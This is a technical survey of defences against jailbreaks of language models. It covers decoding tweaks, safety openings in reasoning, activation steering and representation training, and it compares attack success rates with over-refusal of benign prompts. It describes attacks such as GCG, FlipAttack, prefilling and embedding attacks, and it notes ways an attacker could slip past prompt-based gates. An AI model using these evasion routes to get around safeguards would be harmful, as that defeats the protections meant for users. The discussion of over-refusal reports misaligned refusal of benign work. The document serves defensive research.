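The second row is a missed attack and the fourth is an over-refusal, although the classifier classified every continuation correctly. The errors arise one step earlier, when the model completes the refusal with a reason. The opening is the same in all four rows, so the reason has to come from the user's words. A fictional frame contains many harmless things the model can cite, which may be why ReNeLLM did so well. If a benign question sounds alarming, the model can cite the harm it mentions. When the system misses an attack, its last step passes the request to the model with no defence.

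### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) change the probabilities of the answer's first words instead of fixing the words in advance. They noticed that even when an attack had made "Sure" Vicuna's most likely first token, "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the most likely alternatives, so getting a refusal only required making those tokens more likely.

The push comes from a second copy of the model, called the expert. Xu and colleagues fine-tune it on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful queries, at most 72 examples in all, which takes under a minute. For the first two tokens of each answer, both copies make predictions. The software lists the tokens that rank near the top for both, extending the list until it holds at least five, and gives each token t on it the score

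P(t) = p(t) + α (p′(t) − p(t)),

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is 3. It rescales the scores to sum to 1 and picks a token. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original gives "Sure" 60% and "I" 20%, while the expert gives them 45% and 35%. The score for "Sure" is 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15, and the score for "I" is 0.20 + 3 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.65. The answer opens with "I", although both copies gave "Sure" a higher probability. If both copies had given the same probabilities, the formula would have left them unchanged.

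The user's wording therefore affects the defence by making the two copies disagree. A disguise that works equally well on both copies gets past the defence, and a benign question that sounds alarming can trigger the expert much as a harmful one does. The expert was trained without benign examples, and on its own it tended to refuse harmless prompts. Vicuna scored 6.70 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, while its expert scored 3.46. Using the expert for only the first two tokens kept the score at 6.63.

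SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six attacks on Vicuna from 40–100% to 0–9%. It increased generation time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The defence helped much less on Dolphin, a model tuned to be uncensored, where the nested-story attack DeepInception succeeded every time with or without it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, SafeDecoding lowered the success rate of the ReNeLLM attack on Vicuna only from 100% to 92%.

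### Refusals followed by compliance

Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused a harmful query and then agreed to it in 31 of 250 responses. In their example, a DeepInception prompt to Guanaco requests layers of characters who design a weapon for an assassination. The answer begins with an apology for being unable to create a story with more than five characters, then gives an overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon. The apology has nothing to do with harm, but phrase matching counts the attack as blocked because the answer contains "I am sorry".

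In *SAID*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "deceptive refusal" and argue that it makes such defences look safer than they are. They also object that methods like SafeDecoding frequently put a refusal in front of a harmless answer. They were promoting a rival defence, but when they retested SafeDecoding with harm scores instead of phrase matching, much of its protection remained. On Guanaco, the average harm score over six attacks fell from 4.16 to 1.62. The exception was a newer attack that exploits how software assembles the prompt, where Vicuna's score fell only from 3.70 to 3.58. SafeDecoding also made benign answers less helpful, lowering Guanaco's helpfulness score from 3.96 to 3.22 and Llama 2's from 4.04 to 3.73.

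Prefix Guidance has a worse version of the same measurement problem, because its openings for Vicuna and Guanaco contain "I'm sorry". Once the classifier flags a request, phrase matching counts the answer as a refusal whatever comes next. Against DeepInception on Guanaco, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 12%, but the harm score fell only from 4.26 to 3.18. Even if the successful 12% all scored 5, the answers counted as refusals would still have averaged about 2.9. Unlike *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), neither defence checks the answer again later.

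### Safety openings in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a defender can place safety text at the start of that working. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Let's think about safety first". In the simpler version, the software inserts the sentence for every request. In the trained version, the model learns to write it when a prompt is harmful, without being trained on what to write after it. Training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way took 40 harmful prompts, 40 maths problems and a minute and a half.

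The trained version cut the success rate of a collection of role-play jailbreaks on this model from 82.7% to 5.7%, and that of PAIR from 95.0% to 26.3%. The inserted sentence had a smaller effect, lowering the average harmfulness score on two sets of harmful prompts from 36.8% to 15.3%. It hardly changed average accuracy on three maths and science tests.

Jeung and colleagues also trained the model with two blunter openings:

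| Trained opening | Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | MATH500 accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0% | 75.8% | 36.7% |

Both blunter openings state a verdict before the model has considered the request, and each led it to refuse a harmless currency-conversion problem. The milder sentence leaves the verdict open. On average, the model wrote it 0.22 times per maths problem, 1.71 times per direct harmful request and more than eight times per PAIR attack. The model has therefore learned to write the sentence more often for harmful requests, but it also writes it for some harmless ones, which the training did not intend.

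*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests first-person safety text, such as "I am a safe and responsible assistant". On open DeepSeek models, the text raised refusals of unsafe prompts by up to 40.0% on XSTest and 26.9% on SORRY-Bench. Inserting it at the start of the reasoning worked better than inserting it at the end or after words like "wait". The researchers also found that during reasoning, a model attends mostly to the reasoning itself and much less to the prompt, which may give safety text in the reasoning an advantage over a reminder beside the request.

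Maths problems don't test whether a defence refuses benign requests that sound alarming. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, independently measured both successful attacks and over-refusal, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign prompts. In their tests, defences applied while a reasoning model runs, including the one from Jeung and colleagues, either had little effect or reduced successful attacks but increased over-refusal.

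Other experiments by Ri and colleagues suggest why. They trained probes on the hidden state of the first reasoning token in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Given one request that the model would eventually refuse and one that it would answer, the probes ranked the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. Probes given only the first token's text did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had written any reasoning. Once the researchers fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. A safety sentence at the start can still change that decision, but by then the model has processed the whole request, and its hidden state already indicates whether it is likely to refuse or answer.

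## Steering hidden states while the model runs

A hidden state near the end of a request already indicates whether the model is likely to refuse, so a defender can try to change that state directly. The simplest method adds the same vector for every request, which makes the model refuse far too often. Later methods vary the change by request.

### Computing and adding the refusal direction

The defender starts with one set of requests that the model refuses, usually harmful ones, and another set that it answers. The software runs the model on both and records the hidden state h of each request's last token at a chosen layer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

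r = (average of h over refused requests) − (average of h over answered requests).

When a new request arrives, the software adds a multiple of r at the same layer:

h′ = h + αr.

The remaining layers continue from h′. α sets the strength of the push. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that a weak push may have no effect and a strong one can make the text incoherent.

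Researchers choose the two sets in different ways. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) contrasts harmful questions with ordinary instructions, which differ in topic as well as in how the model responds. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) splits 720 harmful prompts into those the model refused and those it answered, so both sets are about harmful things. Lee and colleagues used only ordinary instructions and followed each with the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of an agreement ("Sure! Let me"). They averaged the hidden states over the opening, so their vector reflects how a refusal is worded more than what a harmful request looks like.

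### A benign request pushed over the boundary

Suppose each hidden state contains only two numbers and the model refuses whenever their sum is above 4. The defender has two harmful requests, at (5, 2) and (3, 2), and two benign ones, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 0), so their difference is r = (2, 2). With α = 0.5, the software adds (1, 1) to every hidden state.

| Invented request | Before | Sum | After | Sum | Result |
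|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and plain | (3, 2) | 5 | (4, 3) | 7 | still refused |
| Harmful but disguised | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | (2.5, 2) | 4.5 | now refused |
| Benign but alarming | (3, 0) | 3 | (4, 1) | 5 | now refused |
| Benign and ordinary | (1, 0) | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | still answered |

The steering makes the model refuse the disguised request, which was not in the original sets. Like fixed safety text, it also makes the model refuse the benign request that sounds alarming. A smaller α would not help, because the model starts refusing the benign request once α exceeds 0.25 and the disguised one only once α exceeds 0.375.

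Sheng and colleagues measured the same problem on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a fixed refusal vector reduced the average success rate of seven jailbreak attacks from 51% to zero, but it also reduced the share of XSTest's benign questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 4.0%. The steered model declined to summarise the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*.

A fixed vector can also damage abilities unrelated to refusing. With the vector, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of XSTest, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 96% to 1%. When Sheng and colleagues gave Llama an encoded harmful request, the steered model produced garbled text. Their judge model had to label every answer either "reject" or "jailbreak", so some of the vector's perfect score may come from garbled answers rather than refusals.

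One remedy is to refine the vector but still apply it to every request. Sheng and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called Surgical, which removes the part of the vector associated with false refusals. On Llama it cut the average attack success rate to 17%, but the share of XSTest questions answered fell to 62.0%. The other remedy is to steer only some requests.

### Steering past a threshold

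Conditional activation steering, or CAST, adds the refusal direction only when a request's hidden state passes a test. Lee and colleagues base the test on a second vector, the condition vector c. To find it, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each one with an instruction from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary tasks. They averaged the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and set c to the direction along which these averages varied most.

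The steering rule then becomes

h′ = h + g·αr, where g is 1 if the request passes the test and 0 if it does not.

The test uses cosine similarity to compare h with its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c. The similarity is close to 1 if h points almost entirely along c and close to 0 if h is almost at right angles to it. Lee and colleagues compress the projection with a tanh function before making the comparison. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it, keeping the combination that best separates the two sets of training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search chose layer 7 and steering below a similarity of 0.048, because harmful prompts in that model were the ones with almost no component along c.

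Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 new harmless Alpaca instructions. For a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones. These gains are large for a method that does not change the model's weights, but the harmful prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from the same collection as the data used to fit the method.

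Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on less familiar requests. It reduced the average attack success rate on Llama from 51% to 17%, and Llama still answered 90.0% of XSTest. But all three models they tested scored 0% on maths problems because CAST made them refuse. On Llama, the similarity values for most of these problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. Sheng and colleagues were promoting a rival method and might have found a better threshold with more effort, but their explanation fits how the gate works. The fitting data contained harmful prompts and everyday instructions, and the threshold has to put a maths problem on one side or the other even though it may resemble neither.

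Lee and colleagues deliberately use this property. They fitted separate condition vectors for subjects such as hate speech, legal opinions and health, and showed that a developer can combine them into rules like "refuse if the request is about hate speech or legal advice". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one subject, such as health. The reversed rule also worked on subjects missing from the fitting data, such as gambling. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, like hate speech, than when it was closer to them, like legal opinion.

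### A transformation that leaves benign hidden states alone

Sheng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a matrix Δ that produces a different vector for each request:

h′ = h + αΔh.

They want Δh to be almost zero for a benign request and close to r for a harmful one. At each layer they steer, they build Δ as follows:

1. They run the model on about 14,000 benign prompts and record the hidden state of each prompt's last token. These hidden states become the columns of a matrix H_b. Most of the prompts come from Alpaca, and about 900 are maths problems.
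2. They look for directions in which the benign hidden states have almost no component. These are the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ with the smallest eigenvalues, since each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the benign hidden states along its eigenvector.
3. They put these eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a hidden state by P keeps only the part that lies in those directions, so Ph is close to zero for the benign prompts.
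4. They run the model on 2,000 harmful prompts, whose hidden states form a matrix H_m, and find the matrix M that minimises

‖MPH_m − R‖² + λ‖MP‖².

Every column of R is the refusal direction r. The first term makes the result close to r for harmful prompts, and the second penalises large values to reduce overfitting to the examples. The final matrix is Δ = MP.

The vectors at right angles to every benign hidden state form the left null space of H_b, and the null-space constraint restricts Δ to that space. This protects benign prompts whatever M is, because P removes almost everything in their hidden states before M acts.

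In the two-number example, both benign requests have 0 as their second number, so P erases the first number and keeps the second. Both harmful requests have 2 as their second number, and Δ has to turn that 2 into r = (2, 2), which it can do by copying the second number into both positions. With α = 1, the alarming benign request at (3, 0) does not move, so the model still answers it. The disguised request at (1.5, 1) moves by (1, 1), which brings its sum to 4.5, so the model refuses it. No fixed vector could make the model refuse the disguised request and still answer the benign one.

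But the hidden state of an unfamiliar benign request at (2, 1) would also move by (1, 1). The sum of its coordinates would rise from 3 to 5, and the model would refuse the request. If an attacker disguised a harmful request so well that its hidden state was (3, 0), the defence would not steer it.

In a real model like Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, a set of 14,000 benign hidden states will normally have some component in every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. Treating 99% as zero blocked more attacks, but Llama's GSM8K score fell from 84% to 33% because the matrix could then change the hidden states of many more benign requests.

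The table compares AlphaSteer with a fixed vector and CAST in the same tests. GPT-4o judged the answers. The attack success rates are averages over seven attacks that were not in the fitting data.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | XSTest answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 51% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | fixed vector | 0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | CAST | 17% | 90.0% | 0% |
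| | AlphaSteer | 7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 79% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | fixed vector | 0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | CAST | 33% | 93.6% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 75% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | fixed vector | 1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | CAST | 27% | 76.4% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer stopped most of the attacks with very little loss of performance on these benign tests. Its weakest result was on Llama, where requests written in cipher still succeeded 37% of the time.

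Results on benign prompts depended on how much benign data Sheng and colleagues used. With 3,000 prompts instead of about 14,000, Llama answered only 58% of XSTest. The subject of the data mattered less than its variety. When they removed all the maths problems, Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84% and Qwen's fell only from 95% to 91%. The hidden states for maths problems still lay mostly within the space that the other benign prompts covered, so prompts on a new subject don't always fall outside it.

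AlphaSteer needed stronger steering to block unfamiliar attacks such as FlipAttack, which reverses the characters or words of a request and asks the model to restore them. With the steering strength α at 0.4, AlphaSteer blocked at most 15% of attempts on Llama in three of FlipAttack's four variants. At 0.5, the setting used in the main tests, it blocked between 84% and 100% of them. The right strength therefore depends on attacks that the defender may not have seen yet.

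Sheng and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the defended model. The attacker used GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. After 200 steps, GCG succeeded on 42.5% of attempts against the undefended Llama, 20.5% with the fixed vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. The fixed vector had blocked every attack prepared without access to it, so those results overstated its protection. AlphaSteer blocked more of the GCG attacks than the fixed vector did, but the researchers ran only this one kind of search against it.

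### Moving jailbreaks towards requests the model refuses

AlphaSteer pushes the hidden states of harmful requests along a direction chosen in advance. *SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead learns to make the hidden states of jailbreaks look like those of plain harmful requests, which a safety-trained model usually refuses.

Probes were trained at each layer of four models to sort requests into jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and safe ones. From about the tenth layer onwards, they sorted more than 95% of new examples correctly. All the training jailbreaks came from GCG, but when the test included two other attacks, the probes still scored above 90% in most layers of three models and mainly in the middle layers of the fourth, Vicuna. Different jailbreaks therefore seem to produce similar hidden states, which suggests that a defence fitted on one attack might work on others.

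SafeInt changes the hidden state of the last token at layer 12:

h′ = h + Uᵀ(Wh + b − Uh).

U is a different matrix from the one in AlphaSteer. Its few rows are perpendicular directions, so Uh gives the position of h along each of them. Wh + b computes new positions, and Uᵀ maps the difference between the new and old positions back into the hidden state, which changes only along these directions.

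Training adjusts U, W and b with three objectives. The first makes probes in later layers classify jailbreaks as plain harmful requests. The second, a contrastive loss, moves the hidden states of jailbreaks towards those of plain harmful requests, and away from those of safe requests and from their own original positions. The third penalises any change to the hidden states of plain harmful requests and safe requests, the latter taken from Alpaca. Wu and colleagues applied the first two objectives from layer 15 to the last layer for Vicuna, but needed only the last layer for the more cautious Llama 2.

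They tested the method on 50 harmful instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to write the attack. The translation attack translates each instruction into one of six non-English languages.

| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | SafeDecoding | SafeInt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 82% | 8% | 10% | 2% |
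| DeepInception | 64% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 54% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| TAP | 84% | 38% | 12% | 8% |
| Translation | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |

SafeInt's protection carried over from GCG to the other attacks. Its lead over SafeDecoding is less certain, because each instruction is worth two percentage points and most of the gaps are one to four instructions. On Llama 2, SafeInt reduced every attack's success rate to 0%, but so did simple refusal demonstrations.

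Wu and colleagues tested SafeInt on benign requests using the general tests MT-Bench and Just-Eval, and report that it preserved usefulness better than the other defences in most cases. Neither test focuses on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, such as a request for help with a harmless story that uses the elaborate role-play instructions common in attacks. The hidden state of such a request might resemble a jailbreak's. The training penalises changes only to ordinary safe instructions and plain harmful requests, so it would not stop SafeInt from moving the story request towards refusal.

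### Varying the strength by token and layer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision about when to steer from the method of steering. Their system, DSAS, can control the strength of many existing methods. If the method adds αr, DSAS changes the rule to

h′ = h + g(h)·αr,

where g(h) lies between 0 and 1. A token with g = 0.1 receives a tenth of the usual push. CAST makes one decision and then applies the same vector to the rest of the answer, whereas DSAS calculates a new strength for every token at every steered layer.

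The gate g is a logistic regression, a simple probe that outputs a probability. The defender fits it using a source set of texts that show the unwanted behaviour and a control set that the steering should leave alone. At each layer, the software averages the hidden states over all the tokens of a text and fits the probe to separate the two sets. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use averages because nobody has labelled which individual words make a text harmful. When the model runs, the gate receives one token at a time rather than an average, but they report that its probabilities were still well calibrated.

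A small gate like the one in DSAS needs less data to fit. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, AlphaSteer's matrix has about 16.8 million entries at each layer, compared with 4,097 adjustable numbers for the DSAS gate. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this makes AlphaSteer prone to overfitting when data is scarce, which is consistent with its poor XSTest score after fitting on only 3,000 benign prompts. They report that DSAS reduced toxic language more than CAST and AlphaSteer did and preserved more of the model's general performance. Because these results concern toxic language, they don't establish how well DSAS would stop jailbreaks or how many benign requests that sound alarming it would block.

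The probe can give a token a confident score even when h is unlike anything in either fitting set. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and converts it to a probability, so a sum of 3 always gives 95% and a sum of −3 always gives 5%. A more gradual gate avoids CAST's abrupt switch, but it cannot detect that a request differs from the fitting data.

### Changes that nobody intended

A gate limits how often the software steers. It doesn't limit what else the vector changes once the software adds it. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 17 datasets that cover subjects such as bias, flattery, morality and political opinion. They steered one behaviour at a time and measured changes in the rest:

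entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²).

The average covers every dataset outside the target behaviour. Squaring the changes prevents an improvement on one dataset from cancelling a decline on another.

Siu and colleagues steered models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, the opposite of what a defence does. This consistently made the models more likely to agree with the user uncritically (sycophancy) and to prolong conversations. Llama also became much more willing to agree with toxic statements about particular groups, while Qwen hardly changed. The experiments show that the steering vectors affect more than refusal, though steering towards refusal might not have the reverse effects.

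Steering for other purposes also affected safety. When Siu and colleagues tried to stop models from contradicting a text they had been given, Gemma's political answers moved to the left and Llama's to the right. Even conditional steering towards the same goal made Llama partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements. A developer who adds steering for accuracy could therefore weaken a separate defence against jailbreaks. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% throughout, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

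### Where each gate gets its information

CAST and DSAS have a separate gate that the defender can inspect. In AlphaSteer and SafeInt, the same calculation determines both whether and how to intervene, so the size of the resulting change acts as the gate. Sheng and colleagues chose to steer the layers where Δh was much longer for harmful prompts than for benign ones.

| Design | Gate | Tokens it depends on | Layers |
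|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | none | none | chosen by the defender |
| CAST | threshold on similarity to a condition vector | the whole prompt, averaged during fitting | one, chosen by search |
| AlphaSteer | length of Δh | the prompt's last token during fitting | several middle layers |
| SafeInt | size of the learned change | the prompt's last token | layer 12 |
| DSAS | probability from a logistic regression | each token separately | every steered layer |

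CAST, AlphaSteer and SafeInt all learn to detect harm from hidden states that the model computes while reading the prompt. An attacker can therefore try different wordings until the hidden state resembles that of a benign prompt, or put the harmful part in a response prefill, which comes after the tokens used to fit these gates. DSAS also computes its gate on the answer's tokens, so it could respond to harm that appears only there.

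## Training the model's hidden states against harmful output

A defender can train a model's weights, rather than steer the model while it runs, so that hidden states that would normally lead to a harmful answer no longer do. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind that later researchers have modified and used as a baseline.

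### Circuit breakers

Training uses a harmful set and a retain set. An uncensored language model wrote the harmful set, which consists of short harmful requests and answers to them. The retain set, which shows behaviour the model should keep, contains ordinary conversations, XSTest questions and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests.

The software freezes the original model and trains a copy by adjusting LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to its layers. Both models read the same text. Let h be a token's hidden state in the original model and h′ its hidden state in the copy, at the same layer. On harmful examples, the loss is

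L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The loss reaches 0 once the two vectors are at right angles. On retain examples, the loss is the distance between them:

L_keep = ‖h − h′‖.

Suppose a token in a harmful answer has the hidden state h = (3, 4). If the copy has h′ = (4, 3), the loss is 0.96, because the vectors point in nearly the same direction. If h′ = (4, −3), the loss is 0. If the token came from a benign answer instead, the losses for the same two values of h′ would be 1.4 and 7.1, so training would keep h′ near (3, 4).

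At step t of T, training minimises

α(1 − t/2T) L_harm + α(t/2T) L_keep.

Training starts with all the weight on L_harm and ends with equal weight on the two losses. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one GPU.

The table shows attack success rates from their tests, which used the HarmBench judge with manual checks. In the embedding attack, the attacker adjusts the vectors that enter the model's first layer, which requires full access to the model.

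| Attack | Mistral 7B: before | After | Llama 3 8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The training data contained none of these attacks, and MT-Bench scores hardly changed. The prefilling result is especially useful because shallow safety alignment leaves models vulnerable to this attack. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama a harmful opening, the hidden states of the two models diverged as the models processed it, before either had generated a token.

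### What the user sees

L_harm moves the hidden states away from their old direction but doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so the user may get a refusal or an answer that turns into nonsense. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes answers that start to stutter partway through and are mostly unusable. It also finds that the HarmBench judge tends to classify an answer by its first tokens, so it can count such an answer as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breaker has fired, stops the model and shows the user a proper message.

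### How much still depends on the request

A gate that reads the prompt has to recognise every way an attacker might disguise a request. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit breakers need to cover only the harmful outputs, since many prompts lead to the same kind of answer. To train models that already refuse well, they removed the user's request from harmful examples and kept the answer, so the answer alone had to trigger the circuit breaker. If a model starts writing shoplifting instructions into a scene from a novel, the defence can react to the instructions regardless of how the prompt framed them.

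The model can also learn to react to the user's request, because when a harmful example includes a request, the loss applies to its tokens as well as the answer's.

The labelled examples set the boundary between harmful and benign output. Zou and colleagues split the harmful set into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was well protected against its own category, but its protection against the others depended on how similar the harms were. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on cybercrime. Labelling outputs also can't separate a thief who asks for a list of shoplifting methods from a shopkeeper who does, since the list would read much the same for both.

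### Changing the losses

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replace the cosine with a distance. In simplified form, their method, RepBend, minimises

‖h′ − h‖ on safe text − α‖h′ − h‖ on harmful text − βS + γK.

Safe text includes harmful requests followed by refusals. S is the average cosine similarity between the new hidden states of different harmful requests, and increasing it encourages one consistent refusal instead of random output. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on safe prompts, and is used to keep ordinary answers the same.

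Averaged over eight attack tests, RepBend cut the success rate from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. Yousefpour and colleagues also trained circuit breakers, which lowered the rates to 19.2% and 8.6%. With RepBend, the share of XSTest's benign questions that Llama answered fell by only one percentage point, but on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, it fell from 78.7% to 70.3%. When the researchers forced the RepBend version of Llama to begin an answer by complying, it continued with random tokens. They acknowledge that the method may sometimes produce gibberish.

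The distance on harmful text has no upper limit, so training can always lower the loss by pushing those hidden states further away. Simko and colleagues point out that the defender therefore needs careful rules for when to stop. They prevent this with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. Let a be the average of the new hidden states for the harmful examples in a training batch, d a distance and m a margin that the defender chooses. The losses are

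max(0, d(h′, a) − d(h′, h) + m) on harmful examples, and

max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, a) + m) on benign ones.

The loss requires a harmful hidden state to end up closer to a than to its old position, by at least m, and a benign one to stay closer to its old position than to a. Once the gap reaches m, the loss is zero, so moving the hidden state further doesn't reduce it. The benign loss also directly separates benign hidden states from harmful ones, which neither circuit breakers nor RepBend does. Another term keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to the original model's.

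A safety-trained model may refuse the plain harmful requests in its training data, so its hidden states on those requests show little about how it behaves when an attack succeeds. In a second version of their defence, Simko and colleagues insert a small network between two layers and train it to make the model comply. They then train the defence on the hidden states this network produces.

They compared both versions, built on Llama 3 8B, with the published circuit breaker and RepBend models. For the embedding attack, they made six attempts at each of 41 harmful requests and counted the worst answer. REINFORCE-GCG is a newer form of GCG, and StrongREJECT is a judge that scores harmfulness on a finer scale.

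| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (HarmBench) | Embedding attack (StrongREJECT) | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 100% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 13.8% | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 11.3% | 73.2% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with inserted network | 3.8% | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

Whether the inserted network helps against embedding attacks depends on the judge, probably in part because HarmBench is sensitive to opening words. RepBend's GSM8K score also fell much more than its creators' results would suggest. Their average over eight capability tests, including GSM8K, fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. Training with the triplet loss takes more compute, up to 12 hours on one GPU with the inserted network, and it protected Mistral less well than Llama.

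### AnchorRep

An attacker can develop a jailbreak on one open model and use it on another. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, try to prevent this by making the defended model organise harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model called the anchor. For each model, they build a table K of the similarities between the hidden states of every pair of prompts. They then compare the tables using centred kernel alignment:

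CKA = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) × HSIC(K₂, K₂)).

HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. CKA is close to 1 if the two models place the same prompts near each other and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

Training minimises the CKA between the defended model and the anchor, along with four other terms. The first moves the hidden states of harmful prompts along the refusal direction. The second limits how far all hidden states move, with five times as much weight on benign and borderline prompts as on harmful ones. The third keeps predictions on benign and borderline prompts close to the original model's. The fourth, which is optional, trains weaker models on written refusals. The method needs only 30 harmful prompts.

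AnchorRep computes its hidden-state losses at the last token of the prompt. Like most steering defences, it therefore learns its boundary from requests, whereas circuit breakers learn from harmful answers.

After training, at most 1.1% of attacks developed on other models succeeded against any of the five models tested. But before training, only Mistral had been very vulnerable, with a rate of about 36%. Attacks from most source models had succeeded 6% of the time or less on the other four, and only 1% on Llama 3. The researchers also checked the defended models' jailbreaks by hand and decided that some were not real jailbreaks, while the rates before the defence relied only on automated scoring.

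Attacks aimed directly at the defended models had mixed results. AutoDAN's success rate on Mistral fell by 74 percentage points, but TAP's didn't change on Mistral and fell only from 50% to 42% on Llama. Embedding attacks still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models.

In an experiment on Mistral by Wertheizer and colleagues, the CKA term reduced over-refusal, but the other terms were enough to stop the attacks in the main test. Without CKA, none of those attacks succeeded, and refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts rose by 32.4 points. With it, about 1% of attacks succeeded and refusals rose by 4.1 points. These results cast doubt on the researchers' description of CKA as the core of the defence.

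Some answers from AnchorRep models are fluent but useless, such as one that responds to a harmful request by describing an invented device with no workable instructions. Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance and don't count it as a jailbreak in their manual checks.

### Garbled answers to benign requests

If a defence mistakes a benign request for a harmful one, the model may produce nonsense instead of refusing. Wertheizer and colleagues measure this with the benign garble rate:

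benign garble rate = garbled responses / 1,320,

where 1,320 is the number of prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. A response counts as garbled if a gibberish classifier is more than 85% confident or if any of three simpler checks flags it. The checks look for too few common words like "the" (normally under 8% of the text), a single token that makes up more than a quarter of the response, and a ten-character string that appears at least 15 times. Responses that look like code skip the classifier. The researchers inspected flagged responses from the rival defences by hand and found real repetition loops, such as "I'm" over and over.

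| Defence | Llama 3 8B: garbled | Refused | Mistral 7B: garbled | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.0% | 0% | 22.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | 17.4% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| RepBend | 0.1% | 75.2% | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| Contrastive learning | 28.4% | 64.8% | 33.6% | 39.7% |
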